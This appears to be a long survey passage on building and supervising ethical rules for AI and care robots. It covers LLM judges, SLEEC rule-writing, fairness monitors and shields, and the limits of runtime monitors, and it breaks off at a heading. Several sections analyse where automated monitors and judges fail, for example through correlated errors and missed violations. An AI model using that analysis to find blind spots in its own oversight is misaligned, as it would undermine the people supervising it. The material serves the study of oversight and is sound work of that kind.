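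AI developers' own principles leave similar room for interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's models gave different but defensible answers under the same principles, one emphasising social equity and another the market. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better drafting can't fully solve the problem, because even a well-written rule can be interpreted inconsistently in a new context.

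It is possible to look for vague phrases in advance. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method that gives the same case to a panel of judges and calculates the entropy of their verdicts, a measure of how divided they are. If a share $p$ of the panel finds a violation and the rest don't, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of the verdicts, in bits, is 0 if ten judges all agree, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The centre could test its principle on a few dozen invented requests and rewrite the phrases that divide the judges. This wouldn't reveal a phrase that every judge misreads in the same way.

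### The same principle in different words

A judge should give the same verdict when someone rewords a principle without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with records of agents' behaviour and a written safety policy. Three annotators confirmed that the reworded policies meant the same as the original. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even on identical text, so the researchers subtracted that rate:

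$$\Delta = P(\text{changed verdict after rewording}) - P(\text{changed verdict on identical text}).$$

$\Delta$ was as high as 9.1 percentage points for the four small, inexpensive judges tested. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front was the most disruptive change for three of the four. Exceptions also caused the most problems in SLEEC rules.

When the researchers made the policy more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. These figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. It is more worrying that between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts came from equivalent rewordings on unambiguous cases. Half of the main test cases were ambiguous by design, compared with about a tenth of the benchmark they came from, so clear cases would probably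 make up a larger share in ordinary use. GPT-5.6-Sol, a more capable model, showed no excess changes after equivalent rewordings, which suggests that better models reduce this problem.

Some judges hardly respond to the principle. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations, which should have reversed the judge's verdicts. The judge reversed them for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

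People also describe exceptions indirectly. A patient might tell the robot that she feels shaky and sweaty, without mentioning low glucose. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six judges on Korean customer-support conversations, including 36 in which the client only implied that an exception applied. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Most judges gave consistent verdicts when asked again, so asking one judge repeatedly wouldn't reveal that others disagree. Asking for a reason before the verdict narrowed the gap between judges from different companies but didn't eliminate it.

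### One principle among many

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, show that a judge may also interpret a rule differently when it is given other rules as well. In one case, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the full set of 57 rules, which included that one.

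The researchers ran six judges on 500 conversations with rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They counted a judge as inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules differed from the strictest verdict it gave on any single rule. The inconsistency rate was roughly 10–30% with two rules and 40–80% with all 57, and the judges were almost always more lenient when they had the whole set.

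Leniency isn't always a mistake, because a rule to be concise means something different beside a rule to be thorough. Liao and colleagues have no correct answers to check either reading against. Checking rules separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check independently had a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless cases. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When GPT-4o checked rules one at a time, it identified more than twice as many of the violated rules but also raised more than twice as many false alarms.

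However, the leniency also affected rules that the developer treats as fundamental, such as the one requiring an AI to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user. A clinic with such a rule would be safer checking it separately and accepting the false alarms. Making the judge go through every rule in a single response is less reliable, as it made three of the six judges more consistent but two less so. Training a judge to match its own separate verdicts worked better, as did rewriting the ruleset to state how the rules interact.

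### Agreement with people, and shared errors

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong by the standards of the people who wrote the principles. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models and decision models with human raters. The automated judges agreed with each other more than with the raters, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models. One possible cause is that the raters followed unwritten conventions. For example, every nurse on a ward might know that a patient may have cake on her birthday, but a judge given only her diet plan would refuse it.

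Shared errors weaken the obvious remedy, which is to add a second judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each with an accuracy of 91–93%, on judging which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and the second judge would catch 92% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.56,

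$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%,$$

so the second judge would catch only about 40% of them.

The same problem arises between a judge and the system it supervises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the scores of less accurate models because they mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers themselves. The inflation is greater when the judge and the model come from the same company. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors are about as correlated between companies as within them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

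These studies measured errors in answering questions and comparing answers. Errors in ethical verdicts on a robot's plans could be more or less correlated, but many such verdicts depend on ordinary facts. If the robot's language model and its judge both treat honey as harmless to diabetics, the robot will offer honey and the judge will approve it. A program that looked up honey's sugar content in a nutrition table would catch this mistake because it doesn't rely on what either model has learned.

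## How an ethical framework is built for a particular system

Someone has to decide what a supervisor enforces. At the rehabilitation centre, someone decided that a patient with normal glucose should get an explanation instead of a snack. If a language-model judge replaced that rule, someone would still have to make the decision when wording the principle the judge applies. People disagree about whether ethical requirements can be stated precisely enough to check, and about who has the standing to state them.

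Researchers who write rules for robots think that at least part of a value such as privacy can be put in a checkable form. Critics worry about what gets lost, though the two sides partly agree. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), who introduced the method behind SLEEC rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, deny that a set of rules about privacy captures everything that respect for privacy involves. They claim only that rules can protect some of its main features in a particular setting.

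### From principles to rules

Townsend and colleagues explain their method using a robot, then still under development, that would help people get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, a voice interface, a link to a human support team and control of the lights and curtains. The method has five stages:

1. **Choose the principles.** The list starts with the duties that W. D. Ross described, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises, and adds others from law, professional codes, religious custom and public consultation. Nobody ranks them in advance. For the dressing robot, the relevant principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.
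2. **Map them to what the robot can do.** Each principle gets one or more *proxies*, which are things the robot can act on. Consent is a proxy for autonomy, and so is following instructions. The people consulted link each proxy to the robot's capabilities and write default rules where the links suggest them.
3. **Look for concerns.** They ask which other principles each default rule might threaten. Legal duties also come up here. For example, a rule about "distressed" users may require emotion recognition, and the law may then require someone to tell the user about it.
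4. **Resolve conflicts.** Where two principles require different actions, they decide which one matters more in that situation.
5. **Write the exceptions.** These decisions become "unless" clauses. The revised rule goes back to stage 3, and the process ends when nobody raises a new concern about any rule.

The second stage can change the robot as well as the rules. An infrared motion sensor reveals far less about the user than a camera doing the same job. The designers also gave the robot a voice-only line to the support team, because a user who needs help might be undressed.

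Townsend and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and say it leaves aside many questions of feasibility. Calinescu and colleagues have since made the method part of a longer process that also covers checking the rules, implementing them and verifying the finished robot.

### Turning autonomy into a rule about curtains

One of the dressing robot's rules begins with respect for autonomy. Troquard and colleagues give its finished form, with two exceptions. Each step gains something and loses something:

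| Step | Result | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Respect the user's autonomy | Covers every decision about her own life | Nobody can check it |
| Proxy | Follow her instructions | The robot can hear an instruction | Wishes she doesn't voice |
| Default rule | When she asks, open the curtains | A definite trigger and response | Her privacy, if she is undressed |
| First exception | Unless she is undressed, in which case keep them closed and explain why | Protects her from being seen | Her right not to mind being seen |
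| Second exception | Unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them | Relieves her distress | The robot must now judge her emotions |

The finished rule is far easier to check than the principle, but it serves autonomy rather badly. If an undressed woman calmly asks the robot to open the curtains, it refuses and explains why. It opens them only if she becomes distressed enough, although a calm request is usually better evidence of what someone wants. The people applying the method could notice this at stage 3 and add an exception for a user who confirms that she knows she is visible.

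More exceptions would follow. Townsend and colleagues say that a principle can never be fully specified, because a rule that covered every circumstance would be too long to use or learn. In practice, the process of specifying it stops when the participants have no more concerns to raise, so it matters a great deal who takes part.

The choice of proxy can also cause problems over time. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent is a continuing process and may need renewing only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. A resident who agreed on Monday that the robot could help her dress may feel differently on Friday. Because the word "consent" doesn't specify how long an agreement lasts, the robot's software needs some way to decide.

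The principle behind the default rule also affects the result. De Sanctis and colleagues followed the same method for the rehabilitation robot, but based their rule about food on preventing harm. The robot refuses requests for food by default, except when the patient's glucose is low. If they had started from autonomy, the default might have been to give patients food on request unless their diet forbids it. The two versions would treat many patients alike, but if a patient with normal glucose asked for a snack that her diet allowed, the robot would refuse under the first version and agree under the second. Because the default decides every case without a written exception, it is the most important part of the rule to debate.

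Even a complete set of rules would leave some ethical questions unanswered, such as whether a robot should be dressing this person at all. Troquard and colleagues say that the whole system still needs a thorough ethical review.

### From stakeholders' values to requirements

The standard IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. It involves more of the organisation than the SLEEC method does, but it doesn't produce rules that a supervisor can run.

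A team following the standard first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including people who never use it. The team then asks those people, or their representatives, about the system's likely benefits and harms (a question from utilitarianism), its effects on people's character (from virtue ethics), and the duties it might affect (from duty ethics). The team groups the answers under a set of core values and ranks those values with the agreement of the organisation's management.

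Next, the team turns the values into *ethical value requirements*, and then into more specific system requirements. It assesses the risk that the design will fail to meet them and chooses ways to reduce that risk. The team keeps records throughout so that someone can later trace a product feature back to the value behind it.

For the rehabilitation robot, patients might say that they hate being refused food by a machine. The team would file this under autonomy and set an ethical value requirement that a patient can always contest a refusal. This would lead to a system requirement that the robot offers to call a nurse whenever it refuses food, and a requirement for the centre that a nurse comes within ten minutes.

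A supervisor could check that the robot made the offer, but it couldn't make the nurse come. The standard has an advantage here over the SLEEC method, which concentrates on what the robot itself should do, because the best response to an ethical concern is often to change the staffing or drop a feature. Involving management also makes it more likely that someone will pay for the nurse. But it gives the organisation selling or running the robot a say in how much the patients' values count, and a team could follow every step of the standard and still rank those values badly.

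### Learning a principle from cases

The SLEEC method and IEEE 7000 start from general values, whereas Anderson and Anderson start from particular cases in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. They argue that ethicists who disagree about theories often agree about what to do in a specific situation. In their view, ethics looks more divided than it is because hard cases get most of the attention, as disasters do in the news.

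Their program, GenEth, which scores actions on each duty, takes cases in which ethicists agree on the right action and looks for a general principle that fits all of them. Suppose a patient refuses medicine and will come to some harm without it. Telling a nurse satisfies the duty to minimise harm (+1) but violates the duty to respect autonomy (−1). Saying nothing does the reverse, with −1 for harm and +1 for autonomy. The ethicists think that the robot should tell the nurse, so the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one:

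$$(1-(-1),\; -1-1) = (2,\,-2).$$

In this case, then, an advantage of two on harm outweighs a disadvantage of two on autonomy. With a third duty, to maximise the benefit of the medicine, GenEth arrived at a principle for reminding patients to take it. If $\Delta$ is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, the robot should notify someone if

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1 \;\lor\; \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge 3 \;\lor\; (\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1 \land \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge -3 \land \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1).$$

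The table applies this to four cases. The first is the case above, with no difference in benefit, and the others are invented:

| Case | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose does harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Missing the dose loses a small benefit | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept the refusal |
| Missing the dose loses a large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify |
| Notifying is worse on every duty | −1 | −3 | −1 | Notify |

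The first three results are sensible. The last is absurd. It follows from the third condition, which limits how much worse notifying can be but doesn't require it to be better in any way. GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits its training cases, and presumably none of those cases resembled this one. Anderson and Anderson call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional, which seems right. An ethicist who read the inequalities could catch the mistake, but it is much harder to see than the problem with the curtains.

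The method helps when someone challenges a decision, because the program can identify the condition that determined the robot's choice and trace it to the cases that produced it. A patient's family could then argue that their case is different.

However, the principle reflects the judgement of whoever supplied the cases and scores. Anderson and Anderson want a consensus of ethicists, although they describe building the medication example with "an ethicist", in the singular. The patients whose refusals the robot will report have no part in the process. Consensus is most likely in easy cases. Ethicists would probably agree about a patient who refuses insulin in an emergency, but probably not about one who wants a biscuit. Anderson and Anderson accept this limit, and think it would be unwise to let autonomous machines operate in areas of life where ethicists can't agree.

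One proposed test of a finished principle is an "Ethical Turing Test", in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas. The machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. A high score would show that the machine agrees with the ethicist, but not necessarily that it is ethical.

### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test cases, so it needs correct answers to compare them with.

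Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people how a driverless car should behave in an unavoidable accident. Players chose, for instance, between saving passengers and saving pedestrians, or between saving younger and older people. A developer could score a car by how often it made the majority's choice. But the data only describe what the players preferred, and a majority can prefer the wrong thing. Such dilemmas also have no agreed solution, because philosophers designed them to bring out the differences between moral theories.

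LaCroix and Luccioni argue that better data wouldn't solve the problem, because a true ethics benchmark assumes *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Some philosophers think instead that moral statements express attitudes, and others think that all moral statements are false. If either group is right, there are no moral facts for a benchmark to measure.

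LaCroix and Luccioni argue that without moral facts, a benchmark could at best contain accurate data about preferences or social conventions. They consider the objection that a program can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist, so perhaps a benchmark could work without moral facts. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like.

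They add that a benchmark would fail even if moral realism were true, because rare situations are practically endless and no test set can include them all. These gaps are more serious for a care robot, which can hurt someone in an unfamiliar situation, than for a chess program, which can only lose a game.

These arguments don't quite establish that an ethics benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether moral realism is true, so their point about moral facts shows that developers are relying on a disputed assumption, not a false one. The point about rare situations also applies to driving tests and medical exams, which can't cover everything but still measure something. The practical warning is much stronger. If a company used a benchmark score to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's, buyers might trust the car for a reason that the score doesn't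 support.

A supervisor can avoid most of this difficulty, because it only needs a standard that the people concerned have agreed on. Under the rehabilitation centre's rule, a patient with normal glucose who asks for food between meals should get an explanation. People can check whether the robot gave one without first settling whether moral facts exist. This is compatible with LaCroix and Luccioni's view, since they concede that developers could perhaps benchmark social conventions. They would also like researchers to talk about "values" instead of "ethics" and to say whose values they mean.

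In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses medicine. The right response may depend on how critical and urgent the medicine is. The people consulted choose the response in advance, in the form of written rules with exceptions, and the robot follows those rules. The researchers decline to call any such choice morally correct.

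They still want the people choosing to deliberate responsibly and to imagine themselves behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows which position in society they will occupy. Someone deciding about the medicine would have to choose without knowing whether she would be the nurse or the patient. The procedure therefore has a moral standard, fairness, built into it, even if its results don't claim to meet one.

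Relying on a local standard also limits what a test can show. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude from 750 test cases that their supervisor effectively ensures adherence to ethical principles. That conclusion depends on whether the supervisor's nine rules are good ones, which they investigated separately by asking experts.

### Four experts and nine rules

Two of the researchers interviewed four experts, one at a time, about the rules for the rehabilitation robot. For each rule, they asked whether it was correct and effective, whether the researchers had linked it to the right principles, and whether its labels, such as "legal" or "empathetic", were right. At the end, they asked whether any rules were missing. As the interviews went on, they revised the rules in response, making only changes that all the authors agreed to.

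The experts mostly approved of the rules but made some useful changes. The first expert added a rule for patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, and the third expert refined it. The rule for starting a session originally ended with an exception for physical discomfort. After the first expert's comments, it dealt instead with a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The third expert proposed two companion rules, one for patients who agree to leave the door open and one for those who don't.

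The experts disagreed about requests for a patient's data. By default, the robot shares training or medical data with a person who asks. If the patient hasn't consented, or the person asking isn't authorised, it refuses and explains why. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked this exception to autonomy because it depends on consent. The first expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement and doesn't promote autonomy. The second and fourth experts thought it did protect autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert, and the published version links the exception to privacy and explanation.

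The two readings are partly compatible, since a law that requires consent may exist to protect people's control over their own information. The robot also behaves the same way under both, but the reading matters when someone wants to revise the rule. Suppose a patient wants her brother to see her exercise record, and the centre hasn't authorised him. The robot refuses despite her consent. If the rule serves her autonomy, this is a fault that staff should fix, but if it implements a legal duty, the refusal may be correct until someone completes the paperwork. A data-protection lawyer could have helped to decide which reading is right.

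All four experts were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC methods. No lawyer, nurse or patient took part. The researchers chose the experts by convenience sampling, meaning they interviewed people who were easy to reach. The last expert suggested only minor adjustments, which De Sanctis and colleagues treat as a sign that the rules had improved with each round. That is plausible, but people with similar training may also overlook the same things. The published rule for starting a session still has its circular clause about permission, even though three of the four experts had worked on that rule or the rules that accompany it.

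The interviews are reasonable evidence that specialists in the method find the rules clear and well constructed, but weak evidence that the rules suit people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre.

### Widening the group

Kolyakov and colleagues report an experiment in which eight professionals, from fields including law, medicine, philosophy and engineering, wrote rules in the formal SLEEC language. They found the work difficult and slow, partly because the software didn't point out simple errors, such as using an undefined event, and they often had to guess what was wrong. If professionals found this frustrating, care home residents are unlikely to manage it without help.

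Language models could provide some of that help. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an approach that uses them to identify how requirements relate, so that software can check the requirements for conflicts and gaps. In one comparison, people following a structured procedure without this support produced 57 requirements, which were too many to check by hand. Many turned out to be redundant or in conflict. With the support, participants settled on a smaller set within three rounds on average and resolved all the problems the software found. They took at least twice as long, but became more confident that they had written enough requirements to prevent harm. The group using the new approach was a philosopher and a psychologist, so the study shows little about whether the support would help patients.

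Calinescu and colleagues involved the people affected more directly. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the home-care robot's two tasks, helping someone cook pasta and calling for help in an emergency. The researchers attribute the rules to "stakeholders", without saying who took part. Users and carers therefore had a real influence on what the robot does, but they may not have helped decide when it is allowed to overrule someone.

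Involving more people also brings difficulties. Calinescu and colleagues observe that participants without technical training often propose requirements that no one can build, while engineers miss the subtleties of ethical requirements. Calinescu and colleagues recommend training for both groups. Patients would also need time, and perhaps an advocate, to take part on equal terms with the people who design or run the system.

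A local agreement can also leave out the people who bear the risk. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine that the ethical choice for a driverless car is to swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians. Buyers might well prefer a car that always protects the passenger, and the manufacturer would have a commercial reason to sell it. The manufacturer and the buyers would then agree on a standard without consulting the pedestrians, and a supervisor could enforce it perfectly.

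### When people still disagree

Townsend and colleagues (2022) accept that discussion may not produce agreement, and may reveal that people disagree more deeply than they thought. They think consulting people makes the result legitimate even when some still object, and they suggest identifying the conflicts that can't be resolved and adopting a policy for handling them. They warn that leaving such a conflict to a machine wouldn't end it, because people would then argue about whether the machine had any right to decide.

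Calinescu and colleagues are stricter. They say developers may have to cancel the robot if the people consulted can't agree on the requirements. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents the release of a machine that could violate people's norms. Their position is close to Anderson and Anderson's view that machines should stay out of areas where ethicists disagree.

Cancelling is sensible when participants disagree about something serious, such as whether a robot may restrain a confused patient. As a general policy, it would give every participant a veto and treat having no robot as neutral, which a patient who now waits an hour for help with dressing might dispute.

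Some disagreements don't need a common answer. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest adapting the rules to each patient's values and letting patients negotiate with the robot about what it should do. Users of the Superego agent similarly choose their own constitutions. One patient could ask the robot to hold her strictly to her diet, and another could ask it to give one warning and then bring the biscuit. This works best where the choice mainly affects the person making it. It wouldn't help two patients who share a room and disagree about whether the robot should open the curtains.

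## What a monitor can and cannot detect

Even when everyone agrees on the rules, a monitor can enforce only what it can detect. It relies on sensors and logs, which may be wrong or incomplete. Even with perfect sensors, it would have only a finite record of the system's behavior, and for some duties no finite record can prove a violation. Other judgments depend on facts outside that record, such as why the system did something or what happened to people afterwards.

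### Uncertain readings

The rehabilitation robot gives a snack between meals only if the patient's glucose is low. Suppose "low" means below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the patient's glucose is 64, and her smartwatch reports 78. The supervisor applies the rule for normal glucose, so the robot refuses her a snack she needs and explains why she can't have it. The rule is right, and the software has applied it correctly to a wrong reading. Someone checking the log alone wouldn't find the mistake, because the log contains the same 78.

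Staff could make this error rarer by raising the cut-off, but then the robot would feed more people who don't need it. If the watch's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, an invented figure, the trade-off is:

| Cut-off | Patient at 64 wrongly refused | Patient at 90 wrongly given a snack |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 27% | 2% |
| 80 | 5% | 16% |

The right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. If $L$ is the harm of missing a low reading and $S$ the harm of an unnecessary snack, the robot should treat the patient as low whenever the probability that she is low exceeds

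$$\frac{S}{S+L}.$$

If missing a low is 20 times worse, that threshold is about 5%. With lethal force, acting wrongly is the worse error. If killing a civilian is 99 times worse than letting an enemy soldier go, an aircraft should attack only when it is more than 99% certain that its target is an enemy soldier. Both thresholds are ethical judgements, like the weight for autonomy in the biscuit example.

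Arkin's governor has a threshold of this kind. The perception software attaches a certainty to each identification, and before the mission staff set the minimum certainty required for an attack. If the certainty is too low, the aircraft may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get better evidence. Similarly, a care robot could ask for a finger-prick test whenever the watch reads between 70 and 80.

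The governor's check works only if the target-identification software states its certainty accurately. If the software reports 99% certainty for identifications that are right 90% of the time, the governor cannot detect the error, because it receives only the conclusion and the percentage. Arkin and his colleagues call accurate target identification a major assumption of their research, and believe it will eventually be possible despite the confusion of battle.

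The governor's decision depends on how the software has identified the target. In one demonstration, the governor approved an attack on an enemy convoy. If the vehicles had carried refugees and the software had misidentified them as the enemy, the governor would have found the same obligation to attack and approved it. Peacetime tests might not show whether the software identifies targets reliably, since enemy soldiers have good reason to look like civilians.

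### "Never" and "eventually"

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. He showed that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which say that something never happens. If an execution $\sigma$ breaks a safety property $P$, there is a step $i$ after which no continuation $\tau$ can repair the damage:

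$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{1:i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

The monitor has to decide whether to halt a program based on the steps so far. If later steps could still correct a problem, halting would stop a program that might have complied.

"Never enter the private room" is a safety property, and a supervisor can enforce it by halting the robot at the door. "Tell the family if a patient falls", with no deadline, is a *liveness property*, which requires something to happen eventually. If the robot hasn't sent the message after a week, it could still send it tomorrow, so a monitor can never establish a violation from the trace. Halting the robot would prevent it from ever sending the message.

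With a deadline of 24 hours, the duty becomes a safety property, since a day without a message proves the violation. Halting the system still doesn't help, because the deadline passes anyway. So a halting monitor can't enforce some safety properties either, even though it can detect the violation afterwards.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. These monitors can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties, typically by holding actions back until they form an acceptable sequence. Suppose every dose a robot takes from a cabinet must eventually appear in the patient's record. The monitor can hold the command to unlock the cabinet until the robot submits the entry, then release both.

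| Requirement | What proves a violation | A monitor that can only halt | A monitor that can insert or hold back actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the private room | One step inside | Enforces it | Enforces it and can substitute another route |
| Tell the family within 24 hours | A day without a message | Detects the breach too late | Sends the message |
| Tell the family at some point | Nothing | Can only prevent compliance | Sends the message, at a time someone has to choose |
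| Eventually record every dose | Nothing | Can't enforce it | Holds the dose until the entry exists |

The third row shows a drawback of enforcing open-ended duties. A supervisor that sends the message itself must send it at a particular time, so in practice engineers add a deadline that the duty did not originally have.

A supervisor still cannot enforce some requirements. Suppose a robot may remind a patient about her exercises any number of times, provided that it eventually stops for good. A supervisor that cut off the reminders after 100 would also interfere with a compliant robot that was going to stop after 101. Holding actions back also works much better for data than for medicine, because a patient who needs insulin now shouldn't have to wait for the robot to complete its records.

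### Unequal treatment

Suppose a robot refuses a snack to a patient who speaks the less common of her region's two languages. The refusal may be correct. To find out whether the robot treats her group worse, someone has to compare this decision with its decisions about other patients.

One way to check whether a person's language affected how a robot treated her is to compare what the robot did with what it would have done if she had spoken a different language. A monitor can't make this comparison from the trace, which records only what happened. A tester could run the robot twice, changing only the language, but that would be an experiment rather than monitoring.

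The other comparison is between groups over many decisions. *Demographic parity* asks whether the groups get a yes equally often, and the monitor estimates the difference

$$D = P(\text{yes} \mid A) - P(\text{yes} \mid B).$$

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among only those who ought to get a yes, such as loan applicants who would repay.

A monitor can easily measure what a system has already done. Suppose a robot has granted 50 of 100 requests from group A and 25 of 100 from group B. The gap is exactly 25 percentage points. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) shows that a monitor can track an average of past decisions with a single stored number, whatever is producing the decisions. It also shows that no monitor can determine the long-run average without assumptions, because a system that has refused every request so far might start granting every request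 tomorrow and never stop.

Between those extremes is the question people usually care about, which is whether the robot tends to favour one group. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that answer with an estimate and a *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. In the simplest case, the monitor observes everything relevant and the chance of a yes stays fixed within each group. After $t$ decisions on each group, with an allowed error probability $\delta$, their formula gives

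$$\hat D \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

This interval is reliable at any one moment chosen in advance. A supervisor that checks after every decision gets many chances to be wrong, and on an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also give a wider interval that holds at all times at once. At 95% confidence, the two formulas give:

| Decisions per group | One planned check | Checking all the time |
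|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 27 points | ± 57 points |
| 1,000 | ± 9 points | ± 19 points |
| 10,000 | ± 3 points | ± 6 points |

A gap of 25 points is compatible with equal treatment after 100 decisions per group, but by either standard it is not after 1,000. A single rehabilitation centre might need years to collect that many requests, and by then most of the patients treated unfairly would have gone home.

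A monitor needs far more data when it can't observe everything that affects the decisions. Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank with 171 internal states, where the monitor could observe applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not applicants' credit scores. Each update took well under a millisecond on average. But after about 700 million steps, when the estimate itself had nearly settled, the confidence interval still covered every possible value. Narrowing the error to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations for demographic parity. A simpler measure, the difference between the two groups' approvals as shares of all cases, would need about four billion observations, which would take roughly 11,000 years to collect at a thousand a day.

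The researchers blame a very cautious bound on the system's *mixing time*, which is roughly how long its starting point continues to affect its behaviour. A tighter bound would help a lot, but some caution is necessary. Cano and colleagues give the example of a system that rarely switches between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The system is fair in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single coin would report a bias with high confidence, because its data came from only one of the two.

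### Correcting the imbalance

A *fairness shield* is a supervisor that can also overturn decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company in a bilingual country that hires its customer-service team one applicant at a time. The difference between the numbers of speakers of the two languages may be at most 10% of the team's size. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's language, the hiring software's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation, then makes the final decision.

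The shield works out its strategy backwards from the end. A final team that meets the limit has a future cost of 0 and one that breaks it has an infinite cost. For any earlier stage with counts $n$, the expected cost is

$$v(n) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(n_{\text{keep}}),\; v(n_{\text{change}}) + c\,\},$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next applicant and recommendation are of type $x$, and $c$ is the cost of overruling the recommendation. The shield takes the cheaper option each time. Because it needs only the counts and not the order of past decisions, the calculation stays manageable.

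Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets, including loan and criminal-justice records, with sequences of 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. Without a shield, the software broke the fairness limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield it never did, as the method guarantees. Under demographic parity, with a permitted gap of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 9%. Under equal opportunity it exceeded 50% in two of the seven test settings, which would make the software useless there. One likely reason is that information about who deserved a yes arrives only after each decision, so the shield has to guard against every possibility.

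A fair result in each period doesn't guarantee a fair result overall. Cano and colleagues construct a case that works out as follows with periods of 50 requests:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0 of 1 granted | 0 of 49 granted | 0 |
| Second period | 49 of 49 granted | 1 of 1 granted | 0 |
| Both together | 49 of 50 granted | 1 of 50 granted | 96 points |

An auditor who checked each quarter separately would miss near-total discrimination that a check of the whole year would reveal. Whoever chooses the period therefore influences the verdict. In tests over ten periods, a shield that recalculated its strategy from the full history at the start of each period was fair in every run, though the conditions needed to guarantee fairness often failed when fairness was measured as equal opportunity.

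In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) require that the running average never leave a tolerated range after an initial period, which is a safety property, and that it eventually settle in a desired range, which is a liveness property. Their example is a website that shows advertisements from two companies with equal bids. Each company should get between 40% and 60% of the slots along the way, and half of them eventually.

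The shield overturns decisions at random, and more often as the imbalance grows. If $\mu$ is one company's share so far, the shield might overturn another decision in that company's favour with probability $3(\mu-0.5)^2$, which is 3% when the share is 60% and 48% when it is 90%. The short-term guarantee holds with high probability. No trace could confirm the long-term guarantee, which comes from a proof about the shield and the decisions it receives. The proof assumes that the underlying chance of each decision stays fixed, and the guarantees are weaker when that chance changes.

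Random corrections seem fine for advertisements, but they are harder to justify to a patient when the robot refuses her a snack because it has given many to other people who speak her language. A shield can make the totals fair while treating an individual arbitrarily, and a monitor that checks only the totals would still report the system as fair.

### When most alarms are false

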